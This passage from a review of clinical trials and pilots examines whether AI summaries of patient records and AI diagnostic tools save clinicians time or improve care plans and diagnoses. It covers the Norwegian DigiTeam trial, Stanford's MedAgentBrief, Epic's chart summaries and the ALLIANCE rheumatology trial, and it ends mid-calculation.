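The trial ran from June to December 2024. Participants were general practitioners (GPs) or physicians who had graduated within the past five years. In one session outside clinic hours, each worked through the real records of three patients, with names and places changed. One was the 74-year-old man with repeated emergency admissions. Another was a 44-year-old man who had been paralysed in all four limbs since adolescence and had personal assistance around the clock. The third was an 82-year-old man with several chronic illnesses who cared for his wife, who had Alzheimer's disease. For each patient, the physician summarised the medical and social situation and what mattered to the patient, then wrote a care plan.

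The single-source group had only GP notes for two of the patients and only hospital notes for the third. The several-source group had notes from general practice, hospital and, where the patient used them, municipal care services. The DigiTeam group had the same notes as the several-source group, but their screen opened on a short medical history, the patient's priorities, and a timeline of the main health problems. Further pages summarised each problem and its treatment plan, with links to the source notes.

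*Dignity Care*, a set of slides about the trial by Berntsen, Steinsbekk and colleagues (2025), describes the scoring. A geriatrician and two GPs developed an ideal summary and care plan, which the team split into separate statements. Physicians got one point for each statement they included, on a scale from 0 to 67.

The trial used AI only at this stage. Its registration, reproduced by the trial-listing website Syfrah (2025), specifies that Microsoft Copilot would check the answers for each statement, with no information about which group the physician was in. The researchers aimed for a kappa of at least 0.7 between Copilot's scoring and their own. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

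| Comparison | Difference in quality score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Several sources versus one source | +0.5 (−2.3 to 3.3) |
| DigiTeam versus several sources | +6.49 (3.2 to 9.8) |
| DigiTeam versus one source | +6.95 (3.7 to 10.2) |

The several-source group let the researchers test separately whether physicians benefited from seeing more notes and from having someone summarise them. The bottom row combines both effects. The top row shows the effect of access to more notes alone. Its interval allows for a small benefit, but a gain as large as DigiTeam's is unlikely. The middle row compares physicians who had the same notes with and without the summaries and timelines. The gain of 6.49 points is about a tenth of the maximum score, or six to seven more of the experts' statements.

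The size of the records probably explains why extra notes had so little effect. The 82-year-old's record was 3,050 pages long, and physicians using DigiTeam spent an average of 19 minutes and 38 seconds on his case. Reading all of it in that time would have required a pace of about 155 pages a minute. Physicians could only sample such a record, and adding another provider's notes gives them more to sample from without helping them find the relevant parts.

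### How far organisation explains the gain

Steinsbekk and colleagues conclude that the presentation of information matters more than the amount available. The result supports that, but the DigiTeam group also had information that may not have been in the notes. According to Emén and colleagues, who analysed the group's activity logs, some of the material about patients' lives and wishes came from interviews that the project team had held with the patients. The task asked what mattered to the patient, and physicians rated DigiTeam's support highest, relative to the other versions, for the patient's perspective. Some of the 6.49-point gain may therefore come from the additional information. Separate scores for the medical statements would show how much of the gain remains without it.

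The scoring also rewards coverage, because a physician earned a point for including a statement and the registered method has no deduction for a false or irrelevant one. A physician with a good summary can gain points by carrying its contents into the answer. A fuller answer is useful to a colleague who reads it, but the score resembles the completeness score in the Duke trial more than a test of whether the patient would receive better care. The care plans did require more than summarising, because participants had to set out what should happen next.

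### Summaries written by a physician

Seventeen physicians tested successive versions of the tool described in *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* (Emén, Broks and colleagues, 2026). An early version listed extracts copied from the notes under each health problem, and most testers overlooked or ignored them. When the team moved the extracts to a more prominent place, testers found the amount of text overwhelming. They wanted the patient's present condition first, then recent changes, decisions and plans, so the team replaced the extracts with summaries written for the purpose, which testers preferred.

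The author who wrote most of this material had worked as a GP and was now in a team caring for patients with complex needs. She prepared it before the trial, and the participants' working time does not include her hours. Emén and colleagues call the manual work time-consuming and suggest that language models could take it over, but they cite earlier evidence that it is hard to capture all the relevant information accurately in automatic summaries.

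The trial therefore shows what clinicians can gain from summaries written by someone who knows the records and the kind of patient well. A language model that selects information as carefully could produce a similar benefit at far lower cost. If it omits the municipal nurse's note about a fall, or buries it in a page of stable diagnoses, the benefit could shrink or disappear. Testing this would require another group with the same notes and layout, but with summaries written by AI.

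### Why good summaries saved no time

In an abstract written before data collection ended, the Norwegian team had predicted that DigiTeam would reduce the time spent compiling information and improve summaries and plans (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Comprehensive Care with better information overview*).

The activity logs suggest some reasons why that did not happen. Physicians with DigiTeam still opened an average of 8.3 original notes per patient and followed 2.9 links from the summaries to their sources. They spent a fifth of their time in the list of notes. DigiTeam was also new to them, and they had seen only a short instruction video. They spent almost 34 minutes on the 74-year-old's case, which always came first, and just under 20 minutes on each of the other two. Learning the tool may explain some of that difference, although his case may have been harder, or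 the physicians may have tired.

The task was also open-ended. The researchers allotted two hours to the session but set no time limit, and the recorded time included writing. A physician who found the main problems quickly could use the minutes saved to check a discharge letter or write a fuller plan. If many did so, the benefit would appear in quality rather than speed, as it did here. This explanation is plausible, but the logs cannot confirm it.

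The finding of no difference in time is also fairly rough. With about 30 physicians in each group, and times as varied as those in the DigiTeam group, the comparison would be accurate only to within about four minutes either way, so DigiTeam could have saved two or three minutes per patient without the trial detecting it. Usability scores did not differ either, and were around 70 out of 100 in every group. The registered outcomes did not include NASA-TLX, so the trial does not show whether the summaries made the work less tiring.

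### Two earlier tests that did save time

Researchers tried to organise patient data for clinicians long before language models could summarise it. In 2011 a team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota published a randomised crossover trial of a new display for intensive care. Ellsworth, Lang and colleagues identify the display as AWARE (Ambient Warning and Response Evaluation) in *Clinical data needs in the neonatal intensive care unit electronic medical record* (2014). Its designers had consulted an expert panel and studied which data the unit's clinicians needed. AWARE prioritised those data and left out most of the rest, showing a median of 102 data points per patient, compared with 1,008 in the standard record.

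Twenty intensive care physicians, some still in training, each reviewed eight patients, using AWARE for four and the standard record for the other four. The researchers told them the patient was actively bleeding and asked a fixed set of clinical questions. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | Standard record | AWARE |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 58 | 38.8 |
| Time for first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
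| Time for second patient | 125 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time for third patient | 129 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Time for fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per physician | 2 | 0.5 |

Physicians using AWARE were faster, reported less workload and made fewer errors. They got quicker with practice on both displays but remained faster with AWARE. However, the task suited a selective display, because specialists largely agree on which results matter when a patient is bleeding, and a designer can safely leave most of the others off the screen. It is much harder to know in advance which nine-tenths of the data to remove for a patient who has six interacting illnesses and no single urgent question.

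A decade later, a Stanford team used AI to organise the scanned records that arrive with a referral. These records can't be searched, and they often mix clinical notes with fax cover sheets and insurance forms in no helpful order. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review* (Chi, Chi and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's software, which reads the scanned text, finds the dates, sorts the pages into categories such as radiology or pathology, and collects laboratory results in a table. The software does not write a summary, and the full original record stays on the screen beside the organised list.

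Twelve gastroenterology clinicians each reviewed one organised record and one ordinary record, in random order, and answered 22 factual questions about each patient. Answering took an average of 12.8 minutes with the ordinary record (95% interval 9.4 to 16.2) and 10.5 minutes with the organised one (8.5 to 12.6), which is 18% less time. Accuracy was 86.0% with the ordinary record and 83.7% with the organised one.

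Chi and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, and the difference was not statistically significant. This does not establish non-inferiority, for which they set no margin. Treating each method's 264 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of very roughly −8 to +4 percentage points around the difference of −2.3, so the data are compatible with a five-point loss of accuracy.

The clinicians saved time even though the software put about a quarter of the pages in the wrong category. These errors probably did less harm because clinicians also had the original record, where they could still find a misfiled report. Clinicians who were slow with the ordinary record appeared to save the most time (correlation 0.80). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the time saved is calculated from the time spent on the ordinary record. Anyone who happened to get a difficult ordinary record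 would look slow and would also seem to gain a lot from the software.

Participants estimated that the software would save an average of 14.5 minutes on a new patient, whereas the measured saving on the questions was 2.3 minutes. A full review involves more than 22 questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys in which clinicians estimate the time a tool saves them.

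In both earlier tests, participants answered set questions and could stop once they had found the answers. Scout's users filled in templates. The Norwegian physicians, however, had to decide for themselves when they understood a patient well enough. Organising information may therefore save time mainly when clinicians know what to look for and can tell when they have finished. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs to be tested directly.

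### Sixteen seconds against seven minutes

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to summarise a patient's record. Clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds just to read and absorb a record before writing.

Seven British GPs invented 70 patient records for the study, each with ten consultations over at least two years. A different GP from the group then summarised each record in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient, and GPT-4 was given the same instruction. Three GPs who had neither written nor summarised the record rated both summaries without being told who had written which. They gave the GPs' summaries an average of 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00, a small but statistically significant difference.

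The raters judged that GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information but included more superfluous material. They judged clinicians' summaries free of such material in 92% of ratings, compared with 41% for GPT-4's. Accuracy was similar, with 11 reported inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In one of its errors, GPT-4 stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because their blood sugar control was worsening. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown worsening had not yet been done.

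The ratings warrant some caution because raters correctly identified the author about 90% of the time, so the blinding largely failed, and all seven GPs co-authored the study. The records were also short and fictional. However, GPT-4 wrote its summaries between November 2023 and January 2024, and current models are considerably more capable.

The 16 seconds excludes reading, checking and everything that follows, so it would not be the time to a decision even if the summaries were better written. By the end of the seven minutes, in contrast, the GP knew the patient's history. Shemtob and colleagues did not ask anyone to use the summaries to make a decision, and they acknowledge that the effect of using them in practice is unknown.

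Participants in the Norwegian trial who had summaries took about as long as colleagues who had only the notes, although the summaries were ready before they started, which spared them even a 16-second wait.

The time a summary can save also depends on what the clinician would have done without one. A standard GP appointment in Britain lasts ten minutes, and Shemtob and colleagues doubt that GPs can spend seven of them reading. If a GP normally skims the last few entries for one minute, a 100-word summary, which takes about half a minute to read, can save at most half a minute. The summary may still help the GP by covering two years of consultations instead of the last few.

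## AI summaries in everyday hospital and clinic work

Participants in the controlled tests worked through prepared cases with no patients to look after. In everyday practice, clinicians can ignore an AI summary, skim it between interruptions or read it alongside notes they would have opened anyway. Researchers have measured smaller time savings in these conditions than in the Duke trial, and the savings are often smaller than clinicians believe.

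### Overnight drafts at Stanford

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. One laborious part is the hospital course, which recounts what happened during the stay. From 1 August to 11 October 2025, Stanford Health Care piloted MedAgentBrief, a system that drafts the hospital course, on a 24-bed unit in Redwood City, California. Eleven hospitalists, physicians who specialise in inpatient care, staffed the unit. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), they received an email each morning with a draft for every patient and could ignore it.

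The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, an earlier paper by its developers, sets out three steps:

1. Draft. The model writes a first version from just two documents, the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. Refine. It goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, picks out what matters in each, works it into the draft and tags every new statement with the note it came from.
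3. Check. It looks for statements that the notes do not support, then turns the tags into citations.

The last step guards against invented facts but does little to catch facts that the second step missed. The errors that physicians reported fit this design. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, reports that physicians' feedback on 100 drafts noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in only 2.

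The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 unedited drafts. They saw some potential for mild harm in 11, though they mostly thought it unlikely, and considered moderate harm likely in one. That draft recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

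Some omissions would have occurred even with a better model. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that many of the missing items were events that happened after the system wrote its draft overnight, or laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes. Others were details whose importance the model did not recognise. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that some drafts also failed to convey that physicians were still weighing competing diagnoses. Such a draft can sound more certain than the notes even if every statement in it is true.

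The harm ratings may make the drafts look somewhat safer than they were. Physicians used the AI text, with edits, for 219 of 384 discharges (57%), and 88 of the 100 rated drafts came from this group. Only 12 came from the 165 discharges in which physicians did not use the draft, perhaps in some cases because it was poor. Physicians could also report only the omissions they noticed, and those who have just met a patient are the least able to notice them. Yet April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients whom she first met shortly before discharge, and one draft alerted her to a patient's anaemia.

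### Felt and measured savings

The record's logs provided a baseline for only 7 of the 11 physicians. During the pilot, five of them spent up to 2.9 minutes less on each discharge summary, and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. The largest reduction, from a median of 10.7 minutes to 7.8, was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

The physicians' impressions were much more favourable. TechTarget reports that more than 65% felt they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the entire 10.7 minutes recorded in the logs. The researchers' explanation is that revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one from scratch.

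Part of the gap could also come from what the logs measured, which was only time spent in the discharge summary itself. If the drafts spared physicians from rereading notes before they opened the summary, the logs may not have included that saving. But they may also have left out time spent reading the drafts, which arrived by email.

Burnout improved more clearly than time. The mean score on a work exhaustion questionnaire, scored from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 to 1.20 (p = 0.03) among the ten physicians who answered before and after the pilot. The usual threshold for clinically significant burnout is 1.33. The researchers concluded that the main benefit "lies in cognitive offloading rather than clock-time efficiency", but their workload measure only weakly supports this. The mean NASA-TLX score fell from 57.5 to 52.3, but the change was not significant (p = 0.3), and three of the ten physicians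 reported a higher load than before.

With only ten people, the pilot could have missed a worthwhile reduction in workload. The fall in burnout also can't be confidently attributed to the drafts, because the sample was small and no comparison group worked without them during the same ten weeks. A lighter patient load or the attention that comes with a pilot could have contributed.

MedAgentBrief stayed in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, ahead of the launch of a similar tool from its electronic record supplier. MedAgentBrief's safety figures may not apply to the new tool, which could select different notes and make different mistakes.

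### Eighteen seconds per outpatient visit

Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, offers a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes when the clinician opens the chart. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied its introduction among 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York, 17 of whom had complete data. The researchers compared time spent on chart review from August to October 2024 with that from December 2024 to February 2025.

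| Clinicians | Review time per visit, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 3 min 22 s | 3 min 4 s | −18 s |
| 6 slower reviewers (over 3.4 minutes before) | 5 min 58 s | 5 min 9 s | −49 s |
| 11 faster reviewers | 1 min 57 s | 1 min 56 s | −1 s |

The overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and six clinicians took longer than before. The slower reviewers improved significantly more than the faster ones (p = 0.03) and account for nearly all of the 18-second average saving across clinicians. Because the slower reviewers each saw fewer patients, the average saving across all visits was only about ten seconds.

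The logs did not include the time the tool took to generate a summary. Clinicians complained of slow generation for about 10% of the 444 summaries on which they left feedback, so even the ten seconds may be an overestimate. Still, 55% of the clinicians said in a survey that the tool saved them time.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate an AI tool's effect from other changes between the two periods, such as a different seasonal mix of patients, clinicians getting quicker with practice, or an unrelated software update. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, studied junior physicians at an eye hospital in Freiburg, Germany. They compared 11 who adopted an AI tool that suggests the next words of a discharge letter with 16 who did not. The adopters sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, but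 the others also sped up, from 41.8 to 44.4. This suggests that 2.6 of the 7.2 words per minute the adopters gained might have come without the tool. The comparison is still imperfect because the physicians chose their own group. In a survey after the study, the adopters also viewed AI documentation tools more positively, though using one may have shaped that view.

Regression to the mean could also explain the larger gain among slower reviewers. Suppose a cardiologist usually spends four minutes on a chart but spent five in the autumn, when she took over a retiring colleague's most complicated patients. The autumn figures put her among the slow reviewers. By winter she knows those patients and is back to four minutes, so the tool appears to have saved her a minute. When researchers select people for unusually high or low figures, those people's next figures tend to be closer to their usual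 ones.

If the average and spread of all clinicians' times stay the same, the expected size of this effect is:

expected change = −(1 − r) × (clinician's first average − group's first average)

The slower reviewers started 156 seconds above the group average and the faster ones 85 seconds below it. If the correlation between clinicians' averages in the two periods were 0.9, the slower group's average would fall by about 16 seconds and the faster group's would rise by about 8, a difference of 24 seconds even if the tool had no effect. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference would be 48 seconds, which matches what the researchers observed.

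The actual correlation was probably higher. Silberlust and colleagues reported that each additional minute of initial review time was associated with another 8.6 seconds saved, and that this relationship explained 24% of the variation in time saved. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.96, so regression to the mean would explain only about 10 of the 48 seconds. This is a rough estimate based on 17 clinicians, and it does not show that the tool explains the rest. Silberlust and colleagues also call for a matched control group. The pattern is still plausible, since a clinician who spends under two minutes on a chart has little time to save.

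The clinicians in the study had volunteered and had experience with digital projects, so they were probably more willing than most to make the tool work. Nearly 23% of them sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from reading less of the original record, which is safe only if the summary contains what the clinician needs. In one case, the tool wrongly described a patient as not taking a blood thinner.

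### Proofreading in a breast surgery clinic

Many patients come to the breast surgery clinic at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston after having tests elsewhere. Their reports arrive in different formats, and staff compile them into a PDF. Normally a physician assistant reads the PDF and writes up the patient's history before the surgeon's consultation. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (Park, Sather and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that searches the PDF and drafts the history with page references. The clinic's staff tried it on 62 patients in September 2025.

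They rated 84% of the drafts highly for accuracy and 81% highly for usefulness, but rated 45% low for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25 drafts (40%), and clinicians who reviewed the reports judged that the errors in 13 of these could affect treatment. One draft named the wrong breast, and another described the lymph nodes in the armpit as clear although no one had tested them.

Nobody timed the work, but eight staff members answered a survey after the pilot. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the system saved time. One commented that it saved typing, but that reviewing, reformatting and correcting its drafts took time, so preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". Another described "proofing" as a step that did not exist when they wrote their own histories. A third found the content great but said that converting it to one surgeon's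 preferred format took a long time.

These comments correspond to the checking and repairing terms in the time account. To see how they can cancel a saving, suppose that preparing a chart by hand takes 20 minutes. With the system, staff spend one minute requesting the draft and waiting for it, two minutes reading it and ten minutes checking it. A sound draft needs two minutes of reformatting and a faulty one needs nine minutes of repair. These times are invented, but the share of faulty drafts is the pilot's 40%:

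sound draft = 1 + 2 + 10 + 2 = 15 minutes

faulty draft = 1 + 2 + 10 + 9 = 22 minutes

average = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 22 = 17.8 minutes

The average saving is 2.2 minutes. If checking takes 13 minutes instead of ten, the average time rises to 20.8 minutes and the system adds time instead of saving it. Most of the time goes on checking, because staff cannot tell in advance which drafts are faulty and so must check them all. Skipping the checks and repairs would save 15 minutes per patient, but about one history in five would reach the surgeon with an error that could affect treatment.

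How much work the system saves also depends on when it is used, since someone who has already read the whole PDF saves only the typing. Of the eight respondents, four used the system before reading the record, one used it afterwards and three did both at different times.

Park and colleagues surveyed staff on only two NASA-TLX scales, mental demand and time pressure, and found no significant difference in either. Fifteen people answered before the pilot and only eight afterwards, partly because staff had changed, so the comparison could have missed a real effect or reflected a different mix of people. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer system would probably make fewer errors, which would reduce the time spent correcting them. Checking time would fall only if staff had good reason to check less.

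### Larger deployments

ChatEHR is a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the three months after the system's general launch in September 2025. Summaries were the most common request. An automated check of 719 summaries found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record contradicted or did not support, although half the summaries had at most one.

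Shah, Ambers and colleagues estimate that the chat tool saves about $2.2 million worth of time a year. They assume that about 100 daily users make three queries each and that each query saves ten minutes of searching, valued at $120 an hour. The numbers of users and queries come from the logs, but the ten minutes is not based on any measurement. If each query saved 3.6 minutes, the average saving per case in the Duke trial, the value would be about $0.8 million. Even 3.6 minutes may be too much for the many queries that are simple look-ups, such as whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy.

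The time estimate leaves out some benefits. In one case, pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node sample without identifying the cancer's type. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis in records from another institution, which led to a definitive answer.

At the Mayo Clinic, a system called the Daily Dose emails radiation oncologists a short summary of each patient they will see that day, and lists clinical trials that might suit new patients. Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *The Daily Dose*, surveyed its 110 users across three campuses after one month, and 55 replied. Of these, 84% read it daily or several times a week. By their own estimates, 27% saved ten minutes or more a day, 51% saved less than ten, and 22% saved no time. Several valued the summaries most when covering for a colleague whose patients they did not know.

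Holmes and colleagues add up these estimates to about 560 minutes a day, using the midpoint of each answer category. However, the top category, "more than 20 minutes", has no midpoint. The other categories contribute 240 minutes, so the seven people in the top category would have to save about 46 minutes each to reach 560. If they saved 25 minutes each, the total would be 415 minutes. The researchers recorded no working times that could confirm either total. In addition, 42% of respondents disagreed that the emails reduced the time they spent reviewing charts or preparing for rounds.

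Research on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, gives further reason to distrust such estimates. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation. The physicians' perceptions had no overall association with changes in their logged time.

### Randomised trials in clinics

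Two randomised trials address the main weakness of these pilots by comparing clinicians given the tool with clinicians not given it over the same weeks. Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026.

The larger one, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, assigned 284 outpatient clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, either to Epic's summary tool or to their usual work for 90 days. The main outcome is self-reported physician task load, measured on a scale adapted from NASA-TLX. Logged time, burnout, usability, productivity and patients' experience are exploratory outcomes, so any findings on them will be more tentative. The researchers balanced the groups on initial task load, initial chart review time and whether clinicians already had an AI scribe. This should prevent the imbalance that makes differences between slow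 and fast reviewers hard to interpret.

The trial began on 23 February 2026 and the researchers expected to finish in May, according to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*. The tool can summarise at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters at a time, roughly 4,000 words. This may be enough for a routine follow-up, but it would cover only a small part of a record as long as the 3,050-page one in the Norwegian trial. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence against systems that search the whole record.

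The second trial tests Evidently, a commercial summary tool, with 150 outpatient specialists at the University of North Carolina. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)* describes an eight-week comparison, after which the control group also gets the tool. The researchers will measure reported workload and the time and effort spent reviewing records. They exclude anyone who took part in an earlier Evidently pilot, which should reduce the influence of people who already like the tool.

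Neither trial's listed outcomes include the accuracy of the summaries or of clinicians' decisions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that NYU Langone is planning a trial of a tool that drafts hospital course summaries. That trial would cover part of what these two leave out, by measuring the quality of the notes as well as the time clinicians spend on them.

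### Where the saved minutes go

Time savings this small are hard to use. The Stanford unit discharged about five patients a day during the MedAgentBrief pilot. Even if every summary had taken 2.9 minutes less, the unit would have gained only about 15 minutes a day, in short intervals divided among the physicians on duty.

Larger time savings can also be hard to use. Another part of the ChatEHR project screens patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, so case managers avoid reading about 120 charts a day and save roughly four hours. However, Shah, Ambers and colleagues note that those hours do not translate directly into additional work. They value the labour saved at about $100,000 a year, far less than the millions in revenue they expect from the beds the transfers free up.

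Hospital managers may use the time saved by AI summaries to add patients. The MedAgentBrief researchers warn that this could erase the benefit for physicians, epocrates reports. For example, if a tool cut the work on each patient from 30 minutes to 27, a physician with nine patients would save 27 minutes, enough for a tenth. If the hospital added that patient, the physician would work as long as before but have ten patients to make decisions about and ten AI drafts to check.

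Using the saved time for extra appointments is not necessarily bad, since it helps patients on a waiting list. But the hospital cannot count the same minutes as both relief for its physicians and additional capacity. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* links AI scribes to a small increase so far, of half an additional visit per week. UCLA's trial could show whether summaries have a similar effect, because it tracks productivity as well as task load. However, its 90 days may be too short for managers to change clinic schedules, so any pressure to see more patients might only build up after it ends.

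## Diagnosis and treatment decisions on written cases

Trials that use written descriptions of patients score the decisions clinicians make after reading an AI summary, which the studies in hospitals and clinics did not do. In ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in rheumatology (the care of joint diseases and related immune disorders), physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with an AI tool and 206 seconds without it. Their first diagnosis was correct about a third of the time either way.

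The AI in these trials gives diagnostic or treatment advice. It has little data synthesis to do, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the relevant facts.

### The ALLIANCE trial

Phillip Kremer, Johannes Knitza and colleagues released the results at the end of August 2026. They recruited 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatology specialists, from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). One group used Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified in Europe as a medical device. Under the registration, reproduced by Syfrah, the other group could use any resource except language models.

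Each physician diagnosed three cases taken from published reports. The diseases were Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which affects the muscles and skin; and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited illness that causes attacks of fever and pain. The Cogan syndrome case was a two-sentence description of a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes.

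Physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses before looking anything up, then answered again after using the tool or their usual resources. The table combines MedPage Today's figures with those in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| Measure | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
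| First diagnosis correct, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Any of three diagnoses correct, afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 s | 206 s | – |

The percentages are consistent with 126 answers in the Prof. Valmed group and 120 in the ordinary search group. If those counts are right, correct first diagnoses rose from 28 to 42 in both groups. Ordinary searching helped as much as the AI tool on this measure but took more than twice as long.

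The measured time covered looking things up and deciding, with no patient to question or record to read. The outcome was registered as "time spent for diagnosis", which may or may not include the first, unaided answer. Both groups gave one, so the 112-second difference should hold either way, but the percentage saved could change. If the first answer took 40 seconds and the total included it, the search itself took 54 seconds with Prof. Valmed and 166 without, a reduction of two thirds instead of just over half.

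Prof. Valmed's leading suggestion was correct a third of the time, and physicians using the tool were correct at exactly the same rate. Their accuracy would match the tool's if they simply copied its first suggestion, but the match could also have other causes. In exploratory analyses, the researchers found substantial over-reliance on the tool, while physicians seldom rejected correct advice.

A different tool might not have done much better on diseases this rare. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 60 written cases. The first diagnosis was correct in 23.3% of cases for Prof. Valmed, 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35.0% for OpenEvidence, a free medical search assistant. No two systems differed significantly. Prof. Valmed was the fastest, at about 20 seconds per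 case.

Physicians in ALLIANCE were also overconfident. Before they used Prof. Valmed, their confidence in their diagnoses averaged 39%, and 22% of the diagnoses were correct. Afterwards, their confidence averaged 57% and 33% were correct, so the gap widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. The other group showed the same pattern. Physicians who finish sooner and feel more certain have little reason to use the saved time to recheck their diagnoses.

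### Why ALLIANCE does not prove non-inferiority

The adjusted odds ratio for a correct first diagnosis was 0.99 (1 would mean equal odds), with a p-value of 0.979. The trial was too small for this result to show that the two methods were equally accurate.

A rough confidence interval shows how large a real difference could be. Treating all 246 answers as independent gives:

difference = 33.3 − 35.0 = −1.7 points

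95% interval = −1.7 ± 1.96 × √(33.3 × 66.7 ÷ 126 + 35.0 × 65.0 ÷ 120) = −1.7 ± 11.9

The interval runs from about −14 to +10 points. At the lower end, the tool would cause one extra wrong first diagnosis for every seven patients, and at the upper end it would prevent one for every ten. The true interval is probably wider because each physician contributed three answers.

The result would therefore fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points, or even ten. The researchers did not plan such a test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* describes the aim as finding out whether the tool improves diagnosis and mentions no margin.

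Ruling out a five-point loss would take a much larger trial. If the tool truly made no difference, researchers would need about 1,400 answers per group, or roughly 470 physicians answering three cases each, for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. Giving each physician more cases would reduce the number of physicians needed and cover more diseases.

The same uncertainty means a benefit is also possible. Physicians with Prof. Valmed included the correct disease among their three suggestions ten percentage points more often, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.291). Such a difference could matter in practice, since a physician who has thought of a rare disease can order the test for it.

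### Students who took longer and got more right

An earlier trial from the same institute in Marburg had the opposite result on time. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students with ChatGPT got the first diagnosis right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. Those with ChatGPT took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it.

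ChatGPT's first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, but its accuracy varied greatly with the disease. For lupus and granulomatosis with polyangiitis (an inflammation of the small blood vessels) together, the published totals imply that it was right in 67 of 68 sessions. Students using ChatGPT diagnosed these two diseases correctly 61 times out of 68, compared with 14 out of 68 for students without it.

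The third case described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which ChatGPT diagnosed correctly in only 6 of 34 sessions. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. Before using ChatGPT, 25 of the 34 students had the correct diagnosis. Afterwards, 18 did, and the number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis had risen from 1 to 13.

Roemer and colleagues emphasise that students with ChatGPT outperformed ChatGPT alone, which is unusual in such trials. All of that advantage came from the arthritis case, where some students kept a correct diagnosis they had already made. Two of them did so after asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease. On the two diseases other than arthritis, students did slightly worse than they would have by copying ChatGPT every time.

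### Why AI saved time in one trial and added it in the other

Much of the difference probably comes from the study designs. In ALLIANCE both groups answered twice, so the extra round did not favour either. In the student trial only the ChatGPT group answered twice. They first worked through each case with websites and other ordinary resources, as the control group did, and then started again with ChatGPT.

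If the 505 seconds cover both rounds, and the first took as long as it did in the control group, the ChatGPT round can be estimated by subtraction:

505 − 287 = 218 seconds

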